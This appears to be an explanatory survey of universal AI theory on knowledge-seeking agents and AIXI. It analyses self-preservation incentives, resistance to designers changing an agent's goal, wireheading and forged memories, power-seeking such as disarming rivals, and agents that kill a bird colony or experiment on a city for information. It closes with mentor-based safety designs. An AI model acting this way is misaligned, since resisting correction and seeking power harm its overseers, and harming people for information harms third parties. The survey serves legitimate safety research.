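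The environment can easily evade this check by letting the memory grow by ten steps, deleting the last five, changing the last remaining observation, and repeating the cycle. Every recorded action still fits the observations before it, so the agent notices nothing. After 1,000 steps, its memory holds about 500 steps, and the environment has altered it about 100 times.

Orseau and Ring then give the agent a reliable watch, so the record must have the right length. They argue that an environment can still fool a prediction-seeker or a reward-seeker without limit, because both eventually settle into behaviour that a program can predict. The environment can compute what the agent would have done in two different pasts and switch between the two records forever.

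They argue that a knowledge-seeker can be fooled only finitely many times. If a program could always predict its actions, another possible environment would differ from the true one only in its response to actions the agent never took. The agent would never tell the two apart, which contradicts Orseau's proof that it learns. The environment cannot write a record that passes the check without predicting the agent's actions.

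This argument is weaker than it looks. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment might not need to predict anything if it could systematically change the true record to get another consistent record. They do not rule this out. The proof they rely on also concerns agents whose memories are intact. Even if the argument holds, it limits how often the environment can alter the record, and one early alteration may be enough to leave the agent with false beliefs.

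An agent whose memory can be altered might also be able to fake knowledge deliberately. Orseau and Ring define the best policy for such agents using a utility function of the memory the agent will hold, so a knowledge-seeker could do well by arranging for a forged memory. A long and improbable false history would satisfy the 2011 agent, and a false history that pointed overwhelmingly to one hypothesis would satisfy KL-KSA. The delusion box is harmless to a knowledge-seeker partly because the agent remembers using it. Orseau's explanation doesn't cover forged memory, because after the forgery the agent no longer knows that it inserted anything.

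An agent that knows its memory may be false does not even know how many steps have passed. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring suggest judging a memory $m$ by how readily each possible environment would produce it:

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q \text{ gives } m \text{ at } t}\gamma_t.$$

$w_q$ is the starting belief in environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight that shrinks for later steps, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of those weights. An environment that always produces $m$ contributes its whole weight, while one that runs through every possible memory once contributes a small share, $\gamma_t/\Gamma$. They suspect there may be no single correct way to assign such probabilities.

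An agent may also need to choose at random. In one example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only when the action differs from the agent's action at the second step. A deterministic agent always responds to the same memory in the same way, so it gets no reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability gets the reward half the time.

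### Caring about the world instead of the observation

A designer who wants an agent to do a job can't simply replace its goal with curiosity. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that knowledge-seekers have very specialised goals and proposes a way to keep other agents out of the box. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and then computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model. If $q$ is the most probable model and $z$ is a possible history of its hidden states, then

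$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

An accurate model of the world includes the box that fakes observations, so an agent with such a model can predict that a faked observation would leave the world unchanged and make its estimate of the world worse.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the bit one step ahead, and it can overwrite its view of the bit with any value. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its view, it can only guess and averages 0.5. In his other example, the agent has to match a variable it never sees by inferring it from two that it does see. Each step has a 1% chance of an irregular change, so an agent that stopped watching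 would gradually lose track.

Hibbard says that these are two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. He adds that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it has no particular reason to keep its observations accurate. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned any model. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent fails if nothing in its model matches that description. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that the model must be accurate but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

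KL-KSA escapes the box for much the same reason as Hibbard's agents. Its score depends on its beliefs about which model is true, so an observation it knows it invented does not change its score. A reward-seeker's score comes directly from the observation, and Shannon-KSA's comes from the observation's probability, which rolling a die can keep low forever. Unlike Hibbard's agents, KL-KSA needs no description of a goal, but it also does nothing except learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests combining the two approaches: the knowledge-seeker's utility could guide an agent through a training period, until its model is good enough for the designer's goal to take over.

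An agent could also deceive itself by changing its utility function instead of its inputs. Hibbard proves that an agent with a constant discount rate will not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and the environment cannot read or write its program.

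## Does a knowledge-seeking agent try to stay alive?

The delusion box can corrupt an agent's inputs, but it cannot harm the agent. The standard theory keeps the agent's program outside the environment, where nothing can damage or stop it. Without that protection, a knowledge-seeking agent could die and would then learn nothing more. It will therefore protect itself, but only to the extent that it still expects to learn.

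### Agents that the environment can rewrite

Ring and Orseau make their agents mortal by storing the agent's program as text in the inner environment, where the environment can read and change it. An external computer of unlimited speed runs the text. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an action in the inner environment, and a proposed next program for the agent. The environment returns an observation and the program that will run at the next step, which may not be the one the agent proposed.

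The value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$v(h,a) = \sum_{o,\,c} \rho(o, c \mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h') + v(h', c(h'))\,\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's forecast, $c$ is the program that comes back, $h'$ is the history including this step, and $w$ is the step's weight. The original utility function $u$ scores the whole future, but the installed program $c$ chooses the next action. An agent that plans with this formula can foresee what a bad replacement would cost it. Death in this model does not end the interaction, because some program goes on acting. That program just no longer pursues the original goal.

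For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at each step where its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. Learning about dangers helps it avoid them, so it explores as far as it safely can. But suppose one action makes the environment delete the agent's program for a single step and then restore it. The agent misses a point each time it takes that action, so it eventually stops taking it, much as AIXI gives up on the corridor. If the action later became harmless, the agent would never find out.

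### Why a reward-seeker ends up guarding its code

A reward-seeker with a delusion box can show itself a reward of 1 at every step, so it has nothing more to gain from the world and can only lose the ability to keep the box running. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case in which the agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact. Its utility and horizon are the same as the survival agent's, so the two behave identically.

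The argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau think it reasonable that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. The argument also depends on how the simpleton sets the box. If the simpleton kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeker would have no reason to resist being replaced.

The other two agents that use the box are harder to analyse, because they have to overwrite their observations and so cannot see threats coming. The goal-seeker might first try to make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. The prediction-seeker faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it must learn about the world to live longer, but learning means making prediction errors.

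### Surviving in order to learn

The knowledge-seeker does not have an unlimited supply of utility, so Ring and Orseau argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler, related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If the environment replaces this agent with a simpleton that sees only a predictable 0, there are no more surprises, so the agent must keep its program intact to score. Survival is therefore necessary for learning, but it is not sufficient, because an intact program does not guarantee a surprise.

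A survival agent and a knowledge-seeking agent might choose differently between a sealed, empty room and a library whose ceiling could fall. The survival agent takes the room. The knowledge-seeking agent may choose the library because it has nothing to learn in the room, but it will still watch for signs that the ceiling is about to fall. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous".

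The argument has a limit. A knowledge-seeker cares about its program only because the program chooses good experiments, so it would lose nothing if its replacement explored just as well and the agent's utility still counted what happened afterwards. A survival agent, by contrast, would resist being replaced even by an improved version of itself.

Second, the argument fails for Shannon-KSA if it has a fair die with as many faces as there are possible observations, because no other action can have a higher expected score than throwing it. Shannon-KSA is then in the same position as the reward-seeker with its box, and its remaining concern is to keep its program and its die. KL-KSA is not in this position because the throws are worth nothing to it.

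### How many bits is survival worth?

An illustrative calculation shows how cautious KL-KSA would be. Suppose a test yields $g$ bits of information but carries a probability $q$ of shutting the agent down permanently. Another $G$ bits remain to be learned afterwards, and the agent could also learn them without the test. If the result arrives before any shutdown and later bits count as much as earlier ones, the agent runs the test only if

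$$g + (1-q)\,G > G, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad g > qG.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the test must yield more than 2 bits if $G = 20$, but only more than 0.1 bits if $G = 1$. If a shutdown would also destroy the result, the 2-bit threshold rises to about 2.2 bits.

The same quantity is the most information the agent would give up for safety. With a 10% risk of shutdown, it expects to learn 18 bits instead of 20, so it would give up as many as 2 bits to remove the risk. For example, it might repair its power supply instead of running an experiment it could never repeat.

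A risk of shutdown at every step also makes the agent hurry. If it learns 1 bit per step and has a 1% chance of being shut down before each one, it expects to learn about 18 of the 20 bits. It is more likely to miss the later bits, so it does the most informative experiments first. A constant risk works like a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent also prefers reading a fact now to reading it later. An immortal agent could be indifferent between the two and put off reading the fact forever.

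How long the caution lasts depends on how $G$ changes. As the agent works through a finite class of hypotheses, $G$ shrinks and the agent becomes willing to take larger risks for smaller gains. When $G$ reaches zero, the agent has no reason to avoid danger or to seek it, and whether it survives depends on how it breaks ties.

$G$ need not reach zero. An agent can always learn a little more by flipping a coin of unknown bias. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future flips provide about 0.4 bits after 100 flips and about 0.007 bits after 10,000, so the agent's incentive to survive shrinks but never disappears. Without a discount, the expected information from an endless run of flips is infinite, even though each flip provides less and less. The rule $g > qG$ then no longer applies, because the agent expects infinite information whether or not it runs the test. An agent with the universal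 prior has the same problem unless it has a discount or a finite lifetime.

For Shannon-KSA with an eight-sided die, $G$ never falls. Each throw gives 3 bits, so with the same discount factor the agent's future is always worth about 300 bits. No matter how long it has been running, it will accept a 10% risk of shutdown only in exchange for more than 30 bits.

### Trading away the future

A knowledge-seeker that values survival only as a means should sometimes be willing to trade it away. Orseau and Ring tested agents on such an offer, the *Simpleton Gambit*, in their companion paper *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*. According to the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, the agent is offered an extremely high reward, larger than anything else could bring, if it makes itself unable to take any further action except some default one. A utility-maximiser accepts, but if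 it was wrong about the offer, it gets a very low payoff and can do nothing about it.

Only an offer of information could persuade a knowledge-seeking agent to become a simpleton. Suppose the agent has 20 bits of uncertainty but could resolve only 12 of them with its own experiments. A machine offers to reveal all 20 at once if the agent agrees to become a simpleton. KL-KSA accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be honest, while a survival agent refuses however much information is offered. If the agent could have learned all 20 bits by itself, no offer could give it more information, though an agent that discounts the future might accept in order to learn sooner.

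Giving up its future is rational by the agent's own standard, but an agent might also damage itself by mistake or change its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this happens in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent can replace its own policy or utility function at any step. How it uses this ability depends on how it values the future.

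| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Seeks it | Becoming a survival agent |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resisting correction |

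Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 for every position. The hedonistic agent does this immediately, because its future self would assign every position a utility of 1. The realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because its future self would stop trying to win at chess, which is bad by its current utility function. The ignorant agent plans as if its current policy would keep choosing its actions, so it sees no difference between a harmless change and a harmful one.

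Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, for the histories that actually occur. Hibbard's earlier result required that the agent change itself only for a strict improvement, but this one holds however the agent breaks ties. The proof assumes the agent knows what each modification would do, so an agent still learning how its own hardware works could damage it by accident.

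Everitt and colleagues include the knowledge-seeker, with utility $1-\rho(h)$, among the agents their framework covers, so the theorem applies to it. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents are also realistic in this sense, since the formula above combines the original utility with the future program. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker would be dangerous to build because, although knowledge may be hard to fake, the agent could skip the delusion box, replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every history, and then stop learning.

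Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent may remove its own exploration if its designers added it at the expense of the agent's utility. A knowledge-seeker has no such motive, because exploring serves its goal. It would, however, resist a designer who tried to change that goal. If it expected to learn 20 more bits with its current goal but only 5 as a by-product of some useful job, it would give up as many as 15 bits to prevent the change. This is a problem for Hibbard's suggestion that curiosity should guide an agent only until its model of the world is good enough for the designer's goal to take over. The agent would resist less if it had less left to learn.

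### Death as missing probability

The theory had a way to represent death before anyone meant it to, because some programs in the universal class stop producing output and leave the probabilities of the next observation short of 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step:

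$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_o \nu(o \mid ha).$$

An agent is a rule that maps histories to actions, so if no observation arrives, it cannot act again. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. This zero follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to program a fear of death into the agent.

Because death is worth 0, the sign of the rewards matters. Normally, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change an agent's behavior. Here, an agent that knows its environment and has only positive rewards avoids an action that means certain death, since any other action is worth more than 0. If all its rewards are negative, it takes the fatal action, because 0 is the best value it can get. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, since an agent with negative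 rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

Their theorems concern rewards, but the same reasoning applies to knowledge. The 2011 agent has the utility $-\rho(h)$, which is never positive. Suppose it is looking for a hidden number from 1 to 8, and that number is all there is to learn. Finding it gives the agent −1/8, and dying before it is scored gives 0, so the agent prefers certain death to finding the number. Everitt and colleagues add 1 to the utility to fit their framework, which happens to reverse the preference, since finding the number is then worth 7/8 and death is still worth 0.

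The result also depends on how the designer represents death. The designer could instead give the dead agent the same predictable observation forever. The table shows the scores per step after death under both representations.

| Score for each observation | While alive | Dead, with no more observations | Dead, with the same observation forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\xi(o)$ (Square-KSA) | −1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
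| $1-\xi(o)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $-\log_2 \xi(o)$ (Shannon-KSA) | 0 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Expected information gain (KL-KSA) | 0 or more | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, death is the best outcome under one reading and the worst under the other. KL-KSA and Shannon-KSA have no reason to prefer death under either reading.

### The price of ignoring death

Leike and Hutter give an example that misleads Shannon-KSA into choosing an uninformative action, which it values at 0.5 bits, over an informative one, which it values at 0.432 bits. If missing probability stands for death, the uninformative action ends the world with probability 0.5 and the informative one with probability 0.9, so the agent has chosen the less lethal action.

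The agent did not choose that action out of caution. If an action has only one possible observation, with probability $p$, the formula gives it a score of $-p\log_2 p$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 0 when $p = 1$. The agent would therefore prefer an action with an even chance of ending the world to a completely safe action with a predictable result.

Rescaling the probabilities makes the agent choose the informative action, but it also removes death from the forecast, so the agent ignores a 90% risk of dying. If that risk were counted, the informative action would be worth 0.1 bits, since the agent learns 1 bit only if it survives. If surviving either action gave access to another $G$ bits, the informative action would be worth $0.1(1+G)$ bits and the uninformative one $0.5G$, so the agent should choose the uninformative action whenever $G$ is above a quarter of a bit. It can make this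 calculation only if its forecast keeps the probability of death separate from its uncertainty about the world.

Even an agent that accounts for death correctly will tend to underestimate the risk of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that as an agent survives, its belief in a risky environment can only fall relative to its belief in an otherwise identical safe one, because evidence for the risky environment would be the agent's own death, which it never observes. Suppose an agent gives even odds to a world that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and to a safe copy of that world. After 20 steps it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step has dropped from 5% to about 1%. With 20 bits left to learn, it would now give up only about 0.2 bits to avoid that risk, down from 1 bit, even if the real danger is unchanged.

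With the universal prior, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death along the path it follows goes to zero with probability 1, but its estimate for actions it never takes need not. An agent that stays away from a cliff gets no evidence about falling, so it can keep believing a fall would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should be read as a chance of death. They extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, including those of knowledge-seekers, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops making predictions may be a hypothesis that covers only part of the history, rather than one in which the agent dies. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance and valuing a plan by the worst way the history could continue.

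In Wyeth and Hutter's example, this choice determines whether the agent takes a risk. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The other gives 2, but half the time the environment stops before the reward arrives. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, with a weight of 1/2 on the first. Always taking the safe action is then worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the risky policy is worth 4/3, because the smallest reward in this world is 1 and so even the worst possible continuation gives 1 per step. The agent therefore takes the risky action only if it treats stopping as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance either, so the theory has no settled account of which dangers its agents should avoid.

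### Does it also want resources and options?

Survival is one of several things that are useful for almost any goal, and some researchers expect capable agents to seek them all. Wyeth and Hutter think AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators chose, even at their expense. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the general claim in terms of decision theory, defining an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if its goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

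If one situation offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying alive usually offers everything that dying does and more, because a dead agent can bring about only one distribution, which a living agent could typically bring about by doing nothing. Free information leaves an agent with at least as many options, since the agent can always ignore it.

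Most real choices give an agent some options and take away others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the rest equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 25%, leaving each of the others with a probability of one twelfth. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first situation, and an agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second. We therefore can't say which situation gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

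A knowledge-seeker's goal is known, so its incentive to seek power can be estimated directly. Extra options cannot reduce the most it could learn, and their value is the number of additional bits they let it learn. Suppose KL-KSA could learn 12 bits with its present instruments and 17 with a telescope. Although it has reason to stay alive, it would accept a risk of shutdown of up to 5/17, or about 29%, to get the telescope, provided the risk came before it learned anything else.

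The agent's desire for resources has a limit if the class of hypotheses is finite. Once the agent has instruments that can settle every question it has, and is safe enough to use them, a second telescope is useful only if it speeds things up. A universal agent has no such limit on what it might want to know, and any agent that discounts the future will give something up to learn faster. Ring and Orseau's model also leaves out computing power as a resource, because an external computer runs the agent's program at unlimited speed. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) has the environment compute the agent and limit its time and space, so a knowledge-seeker in that model would have reason to want more computing power.

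Showing that an agent would want some resources, such as a telescope, doesn't show that it would want control of everything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses this distinction to object to arguments that power-seeking would lead AI to catastrophe: most people pursue money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Tarsney thinks such arguments are more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because nearly any goal would make that power attractive unless the alternative were already very good or seizing power required a very large sacrifice. For KL-KSA with a finite class, the alternative is very good once it has learned most of what it can. Early on, if it has 20 bits left to learn and rivals pose a 10% risk of shutting it down, disarming them is worth up to 2 bits to it. Whether it would do so depends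 on how much information it would lose through a conflict, including whatever it could have learned from the rivals.

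## Is exploring everything dangerous, to the agent or to others?

An agent can survive and still lose the chance to keep learning, if it enters a situation it cannot leave. Orseau et al. show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau described such a trap to Muehlhauser as a place where the agent's observations are the same whatever it does. Every hypothesis then predicts them equally well, so they cannot change the agent's beliefs. An agent that enters the trap gives up everything it could have learned outside.

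An agent whose only goal is to predict well would enter a trap, because only one future would be left to predict. Orseau noted that a knowledge-seeking agent could do the same if knowledge-seeking meant learning to predict all possible futures, which he called a misreading of his idea. Suppose an agent has ten steps and can spend them reading ten random letters on a wall or sitting in a dark pit. Reading gives KL-KSA 47 bits, and the pit gives it none. The prediction-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau defined, which scores 1 for every correct prediction, expects about 0.4 from the letters and 10 from the pit.

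KL-KSA avoids the pit because there is nothing to learn there, but some traps do contain information. It would enter a library whose door locked behind every reader if it expected to learn more inside than outside.

The result also protects the agent only from traps that its beliefs already point to. Suppose a room holds 10 bits of information, and a door leads with equal probability to a pit with no information or to a library with 20 bits. Going through the door gives the agent 1 bit for learning which it is, plus an average of 10 bits from the library. If later bits count as much as earlier ones, KL-KSA reads everything in the room and then goes through the door. It expects 21 bits in total, and half the time it ends up in the pit.

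An agent that gave the pit no probability would go through just as readily, and might see no warning in the room. Aslanides attributes many of the negative results about general environments to agents not knowing in advance which actions lead to traps. Some methods of exploring make this worse, such as posterior sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its belief, and acts for a while as if it were true. According to a LessWrong post, *computational complexity of rl with traps*, such an agent is more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap eventually.

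### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a similar result for every agent that meets a common standard of success, strong asymptotic optimality for reward in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

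Rewards run from 0 to 1. Under the *No Heaven* assumption, no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's expected future reward close to 1, which would mean near-maximal reward from then on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not receive it for most of the period it cares about.

The proof starts from a lemma that the agent must try everything and can never permanently stop taking an action it keeps getting the chance to take. Suppose it has pressed a certain button $n$ times, keeps getting the chance to press it, and never does so again. There is a second environment that matches the true one until press number $n+1$ and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it acts the same way in both. In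 the second, it therefore keeps passing up a future value of 1 for a lower one, which breaks the guarantee.

By induction, the same holds for plans of any length. If the agent carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it keeps arriving one step short of the possible heaven, and the argument about the button applies to the last step. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent whose prospects were already close to 1 would lose almost nothing by not pressing the button.

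One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump, because it can't leave such a question unsettled.

An agent that keeps taking a fixed risk of destruction will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often, and the probability that the event has not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance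 of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The alternative to destruction is that the agent becomes "incapacitated", meaning that destruction is no longer accessible to it. The paper compares this to mental hospitals keeping pens from patients, since a person with no means of self-destruction has also lost a great deal of ordinary capacity. The word is somewhat loaded, because the definition also covers an agent in a world that was never dangerous. A fence around a cliff does not make the cliff inaccessible if the agent can climb the fence, because it will try climbing it.

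The theorem doesn't say when the destruction would happen, so it could come later than any period a designer cares about. For weakly optimal agents, which need to do well only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that destruction either happens or stops being possible on a regular basis.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, as it does in the corridor. Earlier work treated this as a defect, but Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable, given the consequences of thorough exploration.

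### Is the standard too demanding?

In the forum thread *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter asked Cohen why the paper ends by calling for a theory of how to "parent" artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI. Cohen replied that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right. Parents could steer it towards situations where learning and safety conflict less.

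Another commenter objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this will not happen, the commenter argued, so they can do well without exploring everything. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. As an example of the safe choice, he mentioned slowing down science where a discovery might be catastrophic.

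The objection seems right about the theorem, and Cohen seems right about the wider problem. The proof needs the guarantee to cover an environment where the next press of a button that has been useless so far opens heaven. If a designer stops requiring success in every computable environment, the agent no longer has to keep pressing, but the designer still has to decide which risks are worth taking. A third commenter asked what weaker guarantee could replace the standard without amounting to maximising expected utility. Cohen's only good answer was a result in the paper that compares the agent with a mentor.

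### Does the theorem cover a pure knowledge-seeker?

As published, the theorem does not apply to knowledge-seeking agents. It is about reward, and its proof relies on an environment that might give the maximum reward forever. No environment can give the maximum information forever, because an agent with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite number of bits.

That finite supply also leads to much the same conclusion. If a KL-KSA considers all computable environments and has a prior of finite entropy and a fixed discount factor, the information it can gain is limited, so the value of its best plan must go to zero. This argument is an inference from the published results, not a published theorem.

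Suppose the agent has pressed the button $n$ times, keeps getting the chance to press it again, and never does. One of its hypotheses matches the true environment until press $n+1$, when it predicts something entirely new. Both predict the same things about everything the agent goes on to observe, so the ratio between its beliefs in them never changes. With probability 1, belief in the truth stays above some positive level, so belief in the other hypothesis does too. The next press would therefore always offer at least a certain amount of information, and the value of the best plan could not go to zero. So the agent must press again, and the same argument applies after every press.

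If this is right, the rest of Cohen and colleagues' proof carries over without the No Heaven assumption. That fits their remark that BayesExp and Inq, reward-seekers that explore the way the knowledge-seeker does, try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible.

The inference also makes the trap result less reassuring, because KL-KSA avoids a suspected trap only while it expects to learn more from something else. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that a pit is a barren trap, and expects a jump to reveal only whether this is so. The jump is still worth about 0.011 bits. If the only other thing left to study is a coin of unknown bias, and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent flips the coin about 6,000 times, until all future flips together are worth less than the jump, and then it jumps.

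Several things can delay or prevent the jump. With a finite class of hypotheses, the agent may settle the question by dropping a stone into the pit, if its hypotheses connect what happens to the stone with what would happen to the agent. It would then have no reason to jump. With the universal class, some doubt always remains, but a simplicity prior can make it tiny. A hypothesis that needs 30 more bits than the truth starts with about a billionth of the truth's weight, so the agent may take an extremely long time to test it. Shannon-KSA may never test it if it can roll a good die instead.

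### What the agent would destroy in order to learn

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues emphasizes the agent's own destruction, but it applies to every event. For example, the burning of a library also either happens or becomes inaccessible. For reward-seeking agents that meet the strong standard, the published result therefore covers harm to others too, under the same assumption.

A knowledge-seeking agent is dangerous to others because of how its utility is defined, though this argument is an illustration and not a theorem. The utility function doesn't refer to the things the agent studies, so losing one of them lowers the agent's utility only by removing what the agent could still have learned from it.

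Suppose the last colony of a rare bird lives on an island. The agent can learn 1 bit about the birds' behaviour in each of the next five seasons by watching them. It can also learn 3 bits about their anatomy in a single season by dissecting them, but this kills the colony. The table gives the value in bits of three plans.

| Plan | No discount | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
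| Dissect at once | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Watch for five seasons, then dissect | 8 | 5.87 | 2.03 |
| Watch for five seasons and leave the colony alive | 5 | 4.10 | 1.94 |

A patient agent protects the colony for five seasons, because killing it early would destroy 5 bits of information. An agent with a discount factor below 2/3 kills it immediately. In every column, leaving the colony alive is worse for the agent than dissecting it after observing it, because by then only the birds' anatomy is left to learn.

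A harmless method would save the colony only if it were at least as good as dissection. If a scan revealed the same 3 bits in the same season, the agent would be indifferent, and the birds' survival would depend on how it broke the tie. If the scan's results came one season later, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would value them at 2.7 bits and dissect the birds instead.

The same reasoning applies to people. They are much harder to exhaust as a source of information than a colony of birds, so the agent has a stronger reason to keep them alive and observable. It has no reason to care whether they are well, except where that affects what it can learn. If it experimented on a whole city, the only loss to its goal would be the observations that the city could no longer provide.

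A designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the information gain, but would then have to specify what counts as harm. Knowledge-seeking agents, however, were meant to work without an outside judge of events.

A different intrinsic goal, empowerment, can create another kind of danger. Empowerment is roughly the influence that an agent's actions have on what it will observe. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) interprets one term in the definition of Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI, as an empowerment bonus. Such an agent prefers a region where it has many possible actions and partial knowledge to one with fewer actions, and the paper argues that this often shows up as power-seeking. The conclusion does not transfer directly to KL-KSA, which maximizes information gain rather than empowerment. An agent that fully understood a machine would learn nothing by controlling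 it, but would still have influence through it.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen wrote in the forum thread that exploration isn't safe, and that a person or some other trusted entity should do it for the agent. Three designs put this into practice.

Mentee, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduce alongside their theorem, defers to a mentor whenever it explores and otherwise maximises expected reward under its beliefs. It uses the knowledge-seeker's measure only to decide when to defer, and is more likely to do so the more information it expects from following the mentor for a while. The probability of deferring goes to zero, as it does for Inq's exploring. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and may do better. The proof requires a bounded horizon and a prior that includes both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

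In experiments on a ten-by-ten grid, traps that gave a reward of −30 forever were as common as dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and an agent based on posterior sampling. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into a trap. The test favoured Mentee because its mentor knew where every trap was, and the theory shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalised badly from what it had seen.

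Mentee protects others only to the extent that its mentor does. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an earlier design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that addresses the danger to others more directly. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types replies and rewards. It maximizes only the current episode's reward, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until its rewards are settled, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

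In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all of BoMAI's actions. The probability $p$ of such an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. The average information gained per episode is therefore at least proportional to $p^2$, and because the total information is finite, the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes must also be finite. Cohen and colleagues present this as one way to explore safely with limited oversight when mistakes can be permanent. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Like AIXI, BoMAI requires far too much computation for any computer to run.

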